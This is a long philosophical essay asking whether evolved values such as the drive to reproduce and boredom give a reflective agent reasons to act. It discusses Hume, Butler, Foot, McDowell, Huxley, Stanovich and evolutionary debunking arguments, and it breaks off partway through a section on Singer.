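# Do Evolved Values Such as Reproduction and Boredom Bind an Agent That Can Reflect on Them?

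## What evolution gave us, and what it would mean for it to bind us

In natural selection, an inherited trait spreads through a population because individuals with the trait leave more descendants than those without it. Biologists use this process to explain the opposable thumb and much of animal motivation, including fear, aggression, care of young, and appetites for food and sex. Humans have versions of all these motivations. An evolved value is something people care about because caring about it, or about something like it, helped their ancestors leave descendants.

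Human beings can also find this out. A reflective agent is one that can notice its own desires, learn what caused them, and ask whether to act on them or change them. Such an agent may wonder whether an evolved value gives it any reason to act. This question belongs partly to ethics, the study of how to live, and partly to metaethics, the study of what could make an ethical answer correct. The drive to reproduce and the dislike of repetition make good test cases. No value is more closely tied to natural selection than the drive to reproduce. The dislike of repetition is less closely tied to it, and some writers who reject the drive to reproduce defend the taste for novelty.

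### How selection shapes what animals want

Fitness is success in leaving copies of one's genes in later generations, whether through one's own children or other relatives. A sister counts as half-related because she has an even chance of sharing any variant in one's genome. Biologists use the term "inclusive fitness" when they count the copies in relatives.

Selection has no foresight. A trait becomes common because it helped its carriers reproduce in the conditions they lived in, and it can persist long after those conditions change. The usual example is the taste for sugar and fat, which the American writer on rationality Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, that taste led people to the scarcest and most important foods. The taste has not changed, but a scoop of ice cream holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything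 available then. Someone who follows the taste today may put on weight, find fewer partners and have fewer children, even though the taste became common because it helped people have more. Yudkowsky's conclusion, which he takes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, is that organisms carry out their adaptations rather than calculate how to maximise fitness.

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why people do not simply want fitness, and grants at the start that a creature with that single goal is possible in principle. Such a creature would need no separate appetite for food, since it would eat once it learned that starving creatures do not reproduce. It would have sex only to conceive and would refuse sweets once they did it harm. Humans, by contrast, feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and their sexual pleasure does not depend on first checking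 that conception is possible.

Yudkowsky's explanation is historical. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and inclusive fitness is a newer and subtler idea, so an early human who set out to maximise it would have lacked the knowledge to succeed. Animals were also learning from reward long before any human ancestor could reason about distant consequences. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn because it tastes good stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer, without needing to understand any of this. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the rewards their brains already supplied, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding motivation around one abstract aim. Yudkowsky writes that the single goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", such as sweetness, sex, status, music, love of one's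 children and learning for its own sake.

Birth control is good evidence for the negative half of this account. Once reliable contraception separated sex from conception, people chose to have sex without conceiving. That is hard to reconcile with the slogan of 1970s sociobiology, which the psychologist Steven Pinker recalled in Discover magazine, that people strive to spread their genes. The positive half, that reward came first and planning later, is a plausible reconstruction that the essay argues for but does not test.

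In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026), a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the same arrangement from inside the organism. Heylighen borrows the term "vicarious selectors" from the psychologist Donald T. Campbell for inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. These mechanisms can fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, and over time evolution adds further checks to the crude ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush altogether. Heylighen finds the most primitive version in the membrane of a single cell, which lets some molecules in and keeps others out, and insists that these mechanisms do not combine their results into one score at any level.

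Heylighen and Yudkowsky explain differently why no creature seeks only fitness. Yudkowsky says this is because evolution proceeds piecemeal. Heylighen argues that no single measure of value could work in an open environment, because the interacting variables yield more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate. That argument counts against calculating fitness exactly, but less against a creature that wanted only fitness and pursued it by rough rules, as people pursue most difficult aims. Heylighen also holds that selection eliminates organisms whose stand-ins for fitness go wrong systematically, but this takes many generations, and modern contraception has existed for only a few.

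### Causes, reasons and what "binding" means

This history doesn't settle what anyone should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes explaining moral judgments from justifying them. Scientists who study the evolution of morality want to know what causes people to have certain feelings and make certain judgments, while moral philosophers mostly want to know which judgments people have good reason to accept. The entry gives the examples of killing stepchildren and philandering, tendencies that are probably adaptations in a number of species. If human males turned out to have inherited similar tendencies, that would explain some of their behaviour without excusing it.

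David Hume gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He noticed that writers on morals would describe God or human affairs in sentences built on "is", then switch without warning to sentences built on "ought". The "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume observed, so the writer owes a reason for it. Premises that only describe the world do not by themselves yield a conclusion about what anyone should do. From "selection gave people a desire for children" it does not follow that people ought to have children. It would follow if one added that people ought to do whatever selection fitted them to do, but the argument then depends on that premise, which needs its own defence. Nor does the fact that selection produced a desire show, by itself, that one ought to ignore it.

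Calling the desire natural does not make it binding either. Hume pointed out that vice is as natural as virtue if "natural" means "not miraculous", and that if it means "common", heroic virtue is no more natural than the worst barbarity, since both are rare.

To judge whether an evolved value binds someone, we need to distinguish a desire's force, which is how strongly it moves the agent, from its authority, which is whether it gives the agent a reason to act. The English clergyman Joseph Butler drew this distinction in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), borrowing it from politics, where people distinguish a usurper's power from a lawful ruler's right. Butler imagined an animal that follows bait into a trap and dies. The animal acts in keeping with its whole nature. A man who foresees the same ruin and rushes in anyway for the pleasure of the moment acts against his nature,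 even though he too follows his strongest desire. The strength of the desire therefore cannot explain the difference. Butler concluded that cool concern for one's own good ranks above appetite, whichever is stronger at the time, and that conscience, the faculty by which people approve or condemn their own motives, ranks above all the rest. Without some such ranking, he added, killing one's father would suit human nature as well as caring for him, provided the urge was strong enough.

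Butler thought God had put conscience in charge, and a reader who rejects that will want another account of where authority comes from. But the distinction between force and authority doesn't depend on theology. It requires only that what a person most wants at the moment can differ from what the person has most reason to do, as it does for anyone trying to give up smoking. Hardly anybody doubts that evolved values have force, but people disagree about whether they have authority.

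A further distinction concerns the place a value has among an agent's other values. A terminal value is wanted for its own sake and an instrumental value for what it leads to. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates it with a sister who has pneumonia. Her brother wants her to live, and wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to save her. In the formal version he assigns a utility U to each outcome O, say 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and works out the expected utility of each action A:

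EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Here P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and the sum is over all outcomes. If she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, giving it scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so he gives it. If he learned that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities would change and he would try hard to keep it from her, but he would still want her to live.

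The distinction matters for evolved values because it is easy to assume that people want whatever once served fitness as a means to fitness. Parental love spread because loved children survived to carry their parents' genes, but a parent who loves a child is not using the child to spread genes. Learning that love has an evolutionary cause therefore does not undercut it in the way that learning penicillin won't help undercuts the wish to administer it. If the discovery does weaken the value, it must do so in some other way. The formula does not help identify that way, since it takes the agent's utilities as given and does not assess whether they are worth having. An agent may also be wrong about which values are terminal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* calls finding out "error-prone", because the word "want" covers both kinds and people do not remember how most of their values arose.

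### What "the drive to reproduce" covers

Valuing reproduction can mean at least four different things: sexual desire, attachment to the children one already has, the wish for a child, and concern for the number of one's descendants. The evidence that natural selection produced them gets weaker in roughly that order.

Sexual desire is about as secure a case of an evolved value as any. Animals that reproduce sexually need some motive to mate, and humans share this one with a vast range of related species. Attachment to existing children is nearly as secure. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* notes that in traditional societies, most deaths before adulthood fall in the first five years of life. Women also differed relatively little in how many children they bore, so differences in reproductive success may have come mostly from how many of those children survived.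 That would have favoured parents who looked after their children, but only up to a point. Where disease or famine kills children whatever their parents do, the same reasoning predicts more births and less care for each child.

Psychologists have tried to list evolved motives and check the list against what people report. Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021), in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, derived fifteen motives from evolutionary theory, wrote ten statements for each, and asked 510 people in the United Kingdom how far they agreed with them. The list includes Lust and Nurture (the motive to promote the interests of one's offspring), but not a wish to have a child. The full model fitted the answers badly, scoring 0.317 on a standard index where the team wanted at least 0.9. The team then dropped Comfort and reported support for the other fourteen. Even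 an excellent fit would have shown only that answers cluster in the expected way, not that selection produced the clusters.

It makes some sense that the list leaves out the wish for a child. Before contraception, sexual desire would have produced children and attachment would have kept them alive, whether or not anyone had wanted a child beforehand. Many people do want one, often intensely, and selection may be part of the reason. *‘They are my future’*, a study of women with disabilities in Ghana, lists several competing explanations for this wish, including social norms, the economic costs and benefits of children, desire for physical intimacy and a maternal drive. Several of these could be true of the same person.

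People who want children may not want them on the schedule that would maximise fitness. Women often conceive again sooner than they would like. *Interbirth intervals*, an article on the evolution of birth spacing, argues that if selection has shaped the return of fertility after a birth, the gap women prefer is probably longer than the one that left the most descendants. It warns against confusing "preference" meaning what a person desires with "preference" meaning what selection "favours".

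Concern for how many descendants one has is the motive with the weakest claim to have evolved. Some people care about founding a large family line, but custom and inheritance could account for that, and people who learn about evolutionary fitness don't generally start pursuing it. Pinker, who is childless by choice, wrote of happily "ignoring the solemn imperative to spread my genes" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *A Stone Age mind-blower*). Some moralists even argue that people should have fewer children, or none, for the sake of strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is hard to see how evolution could have distorted anyone's reasoning to produce that conclusion.

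### What "boredom" covers

Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of being unable to engage with what one is doing. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou describes it as an awareness that one's situation doesn't match one's desires. A preference for variety is a desire for one's activities to differ over time, whether or not repeating them would feel boring. Someone may like to take a new route home each evening without having been bored by the old one, and a lecture can bore a listener from the first minute even if they have never heard anything like it. Still, the two often go together. Elpidorou remarks in *The Moral Significance of Boredom* that, with enough repetition, nearly anything can come to bore us, including the people and possessions we love most.

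People also speak of things as boring in themselves. IAI's *The Art of Boredom* gives the example of a goalless football match. A spectator who studies tactics may find it absorbing, while one who came for goals finds it dull, and it is unclear whether either is mistaken about the match. If "boring" only means "likely to bore certain people", neither is mistaken. If it means a real defect, then a life spent repeating one pleasure might be boring even if the person living it never felt bored.

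An evolved preference for variety and an evolved feeling of boredom are both plausible, though neither is as well supported as sexual desire or parental attachment. *Thou Art Godshatter* states that human beings evolved tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge, but offers no evidence specific to novelty. Aunger and colleagues' list includes Curiosity, the seeking of information, and Play, the seeking of new skills, either of which would give people some reason to vary what they do. Boredom itself is not on the list. Researchers have several theories of what it might be for, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boredom* treats it as an open problem whether boredom is one thing or several, so "did boredom evolve?" may have no single answer. Selection could have given people a tendency to find certain things dull, but whether those things have the supposed quality of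 being boring is not a question about ancestry.

*Thou Art Godshatter* ends by admitting that selection also produced the tastes that make a life devoted to fitness look dreary, and asks, "So what?" Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition reply that the characteristic ends of a living kind, including reproduction, help to set the standard for how its members ought to live. Others reply that a history of selection explains why we hold a value but doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act on it. A third view, which draws on a test Christine Korsgaard applied to evolutionary theories of morality, is that an evolved value binds an agent who still approves of it after understanding where it came from and what it does. Value realists hold that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, and would judge evolved values by that standard.

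## The view that the ends of living things set a standard for us

Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher who popularised Darwin's ideas, thought that evolution could justify moral behaviour as well as explain it. Klenk, in *Evolutionary Ethics*, reports that Spencer equated "good" with "higher evolved", which gave his readers a guide to conduct. Frederick Pollock, who studied at Cambridge at the height of Spencer's popularity, recalled that he and his friends expected to "take an active and conscious part in making ourselves fitter". Governments later pursued the same aim. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a patient, Carrie Buck, without her consent because officials expected her to have "socially inadequate offspring". Klenk counts the eugenics programmes of that period as products of the same misreading of Darwin.

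The biologist Edward O. Wilson revived the subject in *Sociobiology* (1975), whose last chapter proposed taking ethics away from philosophers for a time so that it could be "biologicized". Klenk reads this as a proposal about method, namely that scientists should study morality as they study other behaviour. A biologist could use this method to explain why parents feel bound to their children without telling anyone whether to have children.

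G. E. Moore raised the best-known objection to Spencer's project in 1903. Someone who accepts that a form of conduct is more evolved can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas it makes no sense to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that "good" cannot mean "more evolved". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* presents a general form of the argument, which counts equally against defining goodness as whatever most promotes human welfare. Moore was objecting to a definition, unlike Hume, who had objected to inferring "ought" from "is".

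Moore's argument has a gap, because an open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same property. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it was. Even so, Spencer needed a reason to believe that more evolved conduct is better, and natural selection doesn't provide one, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants in the circumstances. Felis's *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* later tried to provide one by treating the fitness benefits and costs of an organism's activities as what is good and bad for it. But a woman who doesn't want children can agree that a child would raise her fitness and still ask why that would make having one good for her.

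### From "deer are swift" to "a slow deer is defective"

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) took a different approach that does not require a general definition of goodness. She followed Peter Geach, who held that "good" makes sense only with a noun. *Moral Natural Norms* (Deligiorgi, 2019) gives the standard examples. "This is a red shoe" splits into "this is red" and "this is a shoe", but "this is a good horse" doesn't split this way, because what makes a horse good depends on what horses are. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot applied the point to living things, drawing on the work of her former student Michael Thompson.

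Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, starts by observing that nobody can describe what an organism is doing without some idea of its kind. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium, but in a California condor it is part of how the bird grows or maintains itself. Thompson calls the kind a "life form" and the sentences that describe it "natural-history judgments", such as "cats have four legs" and "cherry trees bloom in spring".

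Foot liked to illustrate such sentences with "humans have 32 teeth", which is true even though very few people have all 32. It means more than that some humans have 32 teeth, but not that all or most do. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, adds that "the Asian elephant has four legs" would stay true if every living Asian elephant had lost a leg to disease. The sentence describes how elephants live, and each elephant either matches the description or falls short of it.

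Not every mismatch is a defect. In an interview that Voorhoeve (2009) published as *The Grammar of Goodness*, Foot compared two birds. A peacock needs the colour in its tail to get a mate, so a peacock without it is defective. As far as she knew, the patch of blue on a blue tit has no such role, so a blue tit without it would be an oddity and nothing worse. A feature supports a norm only if it does something for the animal's way of life. For deer, the derivation runs as follows:

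1. Deer escape predators by running fast.
2. Escaping predators is part of how deer survive, grow and breed.
3. This deer cannot run fast.
4. So this deer is defective in its speed.

Self-maintenance and reproduction enter at the second step because a natural history describes a life cycle, and the cycle of a plant or animal consists of growing, staying alive and producing the next generation. Foot includes them for this reason, not because she happens to value them. A feature has a function when it helps with one of these activities. The conclusion is neither advice to the deer nor a prediction. Foot pointed out that the swiftest deer may be the first into a hunter's trap, and Levy (2009) explains that this doesn't change the verdict on the slow one, because the verdict depends on what speed does in the life of deer generally.

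### What Foot allows human reason to change

Foot claimed only that judgments about people have the same form as judgments about animals but rest on different facts. She denied that one could argue from "this matters to animals" to "this matters". She told Voorhoeve that an animal that liked alcohol and had enough of it would probably drink itself to death, while human beings can learn what alcohol does and control the urge. So people need temperance as deer need speed. They also need to rely on one another's promises, and someone who breaks promises lightly has a defect in the will, which for Foot means the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them.

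Foot rejects the idea that a person who chooses to have no children is like a cherry tree that never blooms, which would follow if the pattern carried over to humans unchanged. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she grants that lacking the capacity to reproduce is a defect in a human being. But she denies that this makes choosing childlessness, or even celibacy, a defective choice, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good".

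On this view infertility is a defect in the same sense as deafness, and it carries no blame. Deciding not to have children is an exercise of practical reason, so it is judged by how well the person has responded to the reasons there are. According to the encyclopedia, nature is normative for human reasoning but not directly for human action. Justice may even require someone to give up having children. Foot did treat family as a source of reasons in its own right, so a parent who ignored an existing child's needs would be overlooking such a reason. Her account therefore supports attachment to the children one has more than it supports a duty to have any.

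The passage also exposes a difficulty. If reproduction helps to fix the good of deer but doesn't settle the matter for people, something else must say what human good includes. Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, finds Foot vague on this and turns to the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, whose *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) names four ends for judging whether the more sophisticated social animals live well:

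- the survival of the individual;
- the continuance of the species;
- characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain;
- the good functioning of the social group.

The second of these ends, the continuance of the species, differs from fitness because selection can favour a gene that does nothing for the species as a whole. It also doesn't give each member a duty to breed, since a species continues if enough of its members do. The ends on the list can also conflict. A celibate nurse may do much for the group but nothing to produce the next generation, and the list alone provides no way to weigh the two.

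As Jessy Jordan reports, Scott Woodcock turned this difficulty into a dilemma for Foot. Either her natural norms yield morally objectionable verdicts, or she relies on a standard that doesn't come from them. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard does not rest on what is empirically typical of humans, but denies that this is a fatal weakness. Childlessness shows why Foot needs such a standard. "Human beings have children" is as good a natural-history judgment as most, yet she refuses to criticise people who choose not to have them.

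### The rational wolf

John McDowell's essay *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) appeared before *Natural Goodness*, but Hendley notes that its target is the position Foot later developed in that book. In a story Deligiorgi quotes at length, McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires speech and reason. The wolf can now contemplate alternatives, step back from an impulse and examine it. It wonders whether to idle through the hunt and still take a share of the meat, and asks, "Why should I pull my weight?" Someone answers, correctly, that wolves need to pool their energies for their way of hunting to work. McDowell sees no reason why this should impress the wolf.

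The answer falls short in two ways. First, "Wolves need to hunt together" is a natural-history judgment, and like the one about teeth, it isn't true of every individual. This wolf may eat well while the others hunt. Second, even if the wolf accepts that idling would make it a defective wolf, it can ask what is wrong with being defective. David Copp and David Sobel raise the same question against Foot when they ask why a human being should care especially about being a good human being. A person can say without contradiction that all the land mines in a field are defective and that they should be.

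McDowell concludes that once an animal has reason, the nature of its species "abdicates from a previously unquestionable authority" over what it does. In Butler's terms, a reasoning wolf's impulse to join the hunt may be as strong as before, but it no longer has authority. McDowell does concede, in a passage quoted in Haddock's *McDowell, Transcendental Philosophy, and Naturalism*, that what people are born with limits what upbringing can make of them. But a limit on what people can come to value does not give them a reason to value anything in particular.

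The fullest defence of Foot comes from Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, who argue that her critics run together two requests. One can ask for a reason to do something, or one can ask why a certain fact is a reason to do it. Suppose a friend helped me to get a job. That fact is my reason to thank her, and I need no further reason drawn from the human species. If a philosopher asks why such help is a reason for gratitude, human nature comes into the answer. Hlobil and Nieswandt reconstruct Foot's view in two claims:

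1. If a fact is a reason for someone to act, and no other reason outweighs or equals it, the person ought to act.
2. The fact is a reason because reasoning from it to the action is a sound use of practical reason, and human nature determines what is sound.

On this reading, Foot tells people to aim at what a good human being aims at, such as keeping faith and doing good to others, rather than at being a good human being. Likewise, a reflective wolf's reason to hunt might be that the other wolves are relying on it, and wolf nature would explain why their reliance counts as a reason.

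Hlobil and Nieswandt add that the demand to step back has to stop somewhere. If every reason needed a further reason behind it, no reason would ever be enough. Lewis Carroll made a parallel point about logic. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument, but wants another premise before drawing the conclusion, will go on wanting premises forever. Hlobil and Nieswandt also consider a pill that would make people act on a certain consideration. Someone might have good grounds for taking it, such as a large payment, but those grounds would have no bearing on whether the consideration is a reason. Similarly, if an agent could edit its desires and removed the desire to help its child, that would not show that the child's need had never been a reason to help.

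This defence answers the complaint that Foot fails to motivate the wolf, since a true account of reasons need not move everyone who hears it. It is less successful at showing that human nature sets the standard, because the comparison with logic removes an obstacle to that claim but gives it little positive support. Hlobil and Nieswandt also concede that nobody can pick out flourishing human beings to study without already knowing a good deal about what is a good reason for what.

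Thompson goes further and denies that Foot ever meant to justify ethics from outside. He thinks that in the human form of life, considerations of justice are reasons partly because human beings treat them as reasons. Other rational species might reason only about how to get what they wanted, or only about their own advantage. Confidence that justice matters must, at a certain level, be "groundless". This offers little help to someone who doubts whether an evolved value deserves any weight, because it relies on the judgments that person has suspended.

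The replies leave nature with only indirect authority. A couple deciding whether to have a child can consider what they would love about raising one, what they owe each other and what the child's life would be like. Their life form may explain why these things count, but they need not consider the fact that our species reproduces. If someone raises that fact, they have to use practical reason to judge how much it matters.

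### What a trait is for, and why it spread

Biologists who ask what a trait is for often mean the effect that led selection to favour it. Foot distinguished this from the trait's function. In a passage Hendley quotes, she says that to call a feature an adaptation is to place it in the history of a species, while to say that it has a function is to give it a place in the lives of the species' members "at a certain time". A trait can have a function without being an adaptation. Reading is important in many human lives, but writing is too recent for selection to have shaped people for it. An adaptation can also lose much of its use, as the taste for sugar has. Evolutionary history can still be useful evidence about function. Hendley suggests that learning how altruism helped our ancestors may support the claim that it has a function now, and may explain how it came to have one.

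The difference matters most for traits that spread genes but harm their carriers. Bull elk fight each autumn for control of the females, and some are injured or die. Lott argues that this fits Foot's account. Breeding is one of the ends of elk life, and bulls achieve it by fighting, so a bull that fights well is good as an elk. Fighting is even good for him because it exercises his capacities, though a wound is bad for him because it stops him from exercising them. Lott finds the losers harder to explain. He considers comparing them to worker bees, which are typically sterile and none the worse for it, but is not satisfied with this because a losing bull can breed and is trying to. He accepts in the end that the good of one elk may require frustrating another.

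He denies that human good is like this, but admits that Foot's theory doesn't guarantee the answer. Suppose men had inherited a tendency to father children and abandon them, because it left more descendants. That history of selection would give the tendency a function in the biologist's sense. Foot's theory is clearly an advance on Spencer's here, because she could still call the tendency a defect of the will. Children need care and partners need to trust each other, and the number of gene copies the tendency produced would not count in its favour.

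Her critics ask what entitles her to leave the tendency out of the human life form. Chrisoula Andreou, whom Hendley quotes, thinks the reasonable default is that a mixed moral character is naturally sound. John Hare raises a similar doubt about wolves, according to Moral Apologetics' summary of *John Hare's God's Command*. Because whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances, he thinks there is no determinate answer to how common free-riding should be in a species, and so none to whether a free-riding wolf is defective. He thinks Foot's judgments suit an older picture in which each species has a fixed essence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that biologists already rely on life-form judgments whenever they identify something as a living thing. If that is right, it supports making such judgments but doesn't settle which of them are true of human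 beings, which is the question in the dispute about abandoned children.

### Restlessness and the dislike of repetition

Foot's method extends to boredom. "Human beings tire of doing the same thing" looks like a true natural-history judgment, even if a few people are content with repetition. The tendency supports a norm only if it also serves a function in human life, and perhaps it does. A person who never got bored might persist too long at a hopeless task and learn fewer skills, much as a person who felt no pain might leave a hand on a hot stove. If so, being completely unable to feel bored would be a defect. Researchers have not settled what boredom is for, so this step is a conjecture.

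Even if this view is right, Foot's treatment of childlessness suggests that lacking a capacity can be a defect without making a choice defective. A monk who follows the same daily routine for forty years may have chosen well. Restlessness may also need correcting. Foot argued in "Virtues and Vices" (1978) that virtues correct common human tendencies, as courage corrects fear. Fear can be useful, but people still need courage. By the same reasoning, someone who stops visiting a sick friend because the visits have become dull lacks a virtue, however normal it is to find them dull.

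Lott's discussion of zoos bears on what is bad about monotony. Lott argues that a wolf in a zoo is worse off for not hunting, even though it is spared the danger, because a wolf's good consists in the activities of its kind. The healthy food it gets does benefit it, by keeping its organs working. If a captive wolf paced its enclosure, a drug that stopped the pacing would still leave it unable to hunt. Lott makes a similar point about a person whom a regime isolates for years without books, writing or company. The prisoner loses forms of listening, speaking and understanding that only relationships make possible, and would lose them even if the days didn't feel tedious.

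These cases support the value of activity more than the value of novelty. Wolves hunt in much the same way all their lives, and nobody thinks their lives are worse for it. People need more variety to exercise their capacities, since a conversation or an inquiry that never moved on would soon stop engaging their minds. But Lott's argument gives no reason to think that a person who uses intelligence, skill and affection every day is missing anything because the days are much alike.

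Foot also allowed standards to change with circumstances. She told Voorhoeve that foxes need speed less when they move into cities, and that different standards may apply where people have changed their surroundings so that a former defect has become useful. Her one limit was that the circumstances must not be too narrow. A predator in a zoo may do better if it is gentle, but gentleness is still a defect in a predator. So restlessness would not become a defect in human beings just because a tolerance for monotony suits someone to one factory job. If most people came to live in ways that made restlessness useless, her account would allow the standard to change, even though their ancestors had needed restlessness.

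## The view that an origin in selection gives a value no claim on us

Foot looked for a standard in the way human beings live. Other writers think biology offers no standard, so we need other grounds for accepting an evolved value. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley defended this view in an 1893 lecture, "Evolution and Ethics", against those who, like Spencer, hoped to draw a morality from evolution.

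Huxley, in *Ethics Opposes the Biological Struggle for Existence*, an extract from the lecture, accepts that moral feelings probably evolved, but argues that immoral feelings evolved too and so have just as much natural sanction: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Evolution may explain how people came to have good and bad tendencies, but it gives them no better reason than they had before to prefer the good ones. Huxley likewise expected that a complete account of how the sense of beauty evolved would neither strengthen nor weaken anyone's conviction that one thing is beautiful and another ugly.

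He blamed part of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If our hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

Huxley went further and argued that moral progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", which in society means the struggle for existence. That struggle rewards self-assertion, whereas acting morally means restraining oneself and trying to make as many people as possible fit to survive. He did not expect this to happen quickly, because people's inborn nature took millions of years to form and they need much of it to stay alive. Still, he thought that the intelligence people had used to breed sheepdogs from a relative of the wolf could do something to curb human savagery.

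The bolder claim does not follow from the point about the thief. If kindness and cruelty both evolved, the fact that a tendency evolved is no more a reason to fight it than to follow it. Huxley opposed ruthlessness because he already thought it wrong. He also exaggerated when he wrote that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to what succeeds in the struggle for existence, since a parent who looks after a child does good and also tends to spread the parent's genes.

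### The genes and the person

Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) gave this view its best-known image. Dawkins divided the living world into replicators, which pass on their structure by being copied, and vehicles, the bodies that house them and deal with the environment. Genes are replicators, and a human being is a vehicle, or "survival machine". Keith Stanovich, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, uses these terms in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) and reports Dawkins's remark that humans are the only vehicles able to rebel against their replicators. Stanovich tries to work out what such a rebellion would involve.

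A gene's "interests" are shorthand for whatever would increase its share of copies relative to competing genes, since a gene doesn't want anything. Stanovich thinks most people get the relation between genes and persons backwards, because they suppose that genes exist so that people can copy themselves. Reproduction doesn't copy a person, because a child gets only half of each parent's genes, and that share halves again with each generation, reaching one thirty-second by the fifth. Dawkins's example was Elizabeth II, who descended from William the Conqueror but quite probably carried none of his genes. Someone who wants children as a way of living on is therefore mistaken about what reproduction can provide, although there are other reasons to want them.

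A gene's interests can conflict with a person's. *What drives the human*, Prospect's review of the book, gives the example of contraception. Stanovich sides with the couple who use it to achieve their own goal of pleasure, even though they frustrate the goal of conception that the pleasure evolved to serve.

Stanovich distinguishes an analytic system, which people use to reason about their goals, from "the autonomous set of systems", or TASS, which produces quick responses without deliberation. In an example from the review, a person may resolve not to buy a chocolate bar and then buy it, because TASS often overrides the analytic system.

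These are different sorts of rebellion. The person who resists the chocolate overrides an evolved appetite for the sake of a longer-term plan. The couple indulge an evolved appetite and prevent only the effect that made it common. Their choice doesn't show whether sexual pleasure deserves its place in their lives.

Stanovich's language makes the choice between a person and their genes sound like a slave's choice between himself and his master. He admits that he uses words like "robot" to disturb readers into reforming how they think, and that "interactor", the philosopher David Hull's replacement for "vehicle", is strictly more accurate. A simpler reason to side with the person is that genes have no experiences or aims. Not having children may make a couple's lives better or worse, but nothing goes badly for their genes, so nobody needs to weigh a gene's interests against a person's.

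That still leaves people to decide which of their own desires to act on. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* quotes Stanovich's answer: "By rationally self-evaluating, we become self-determining." He wants people to apply the same scrutiny to memes, which are ideas and practices that spread from mind to mind, and to avoid memes that resist evaluation. A woman who decided that her genes had no claim on her, but had a child only because her family expected one, would not have scrutinized that expectation.

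### When a cause gives a reason for doubt

Huxley's argument shows that an origin in selection does not support a value. People often conclude that the origin counts against the value, which is a different claim. Suppose a man thinks friendship is worth having and then learns why the capacity for it evolved. He has as much reason to value friendship as he had before, unless the origin counts against it, in which case he should be less confident that it is worth having.

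The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. A boy whose superstitious grandmother told him that willow bark eases pain learned something true from a poor source. Spencer's followers made this mistake when they took "more evolved" to mean "better", and someone who dismissed parental love as "only evolution" would make it in the opposite direction.

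Some causes of a belief do give grounds for doubting it. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) imagines cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they think him great only because someone brainwashed them. The discovery takes away the grounds they thought they had for this belief, but it isn't evidence that he is a fraud. Philosophers call such a discovery an undermining defeater.

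A cause has this effect when it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true, and the believer has no independent grounds for it. An evolutionary explanation alone is not enough. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (2025) has an egoist point out that human mathematical ability was useful to our ancestors, yet this doesn't make anyone doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Ancestors who reliably got their sums wrong would have fared worse, so selection favoured the right answers. The worry about moral beliefs is that false ones might have served our ancestors just as well.

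A debunking argument is an argument that a belief or value loses support once we know its cause. The arguments considered so far apply to beliefs, but many evolved values are desires, which are neither true nor false. Michael Hauskeller applies this distinction to self-interest in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015). He argues that a person who wants to survive can rationally go on looking after himself after learning why he wants to, but loses a ground for thinking it objectively true that he ought to. Similarly, learning that a woman's desire for a child evolved could undermine her claim that everyone ought to have children, but not her statement that she would love to have one.

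### Singer's selective version

Peter Singer thinks some moral convictions fail this test and others pass. He is a utilitarian, which means he holds that people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Critics of utilitarianism often object that it would require acts nearly everyone finds wrong. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, replies that many such reactions are a "biological residue" of our history and that we should not treat them as data for a moral theory to fit. Hume observed that a man loves his children most, then his nephews, his cousins and finally strangers, and that people's sense of duty follows the same order. Singer points out that this order also matches the share of genes the man has in common with each of them.

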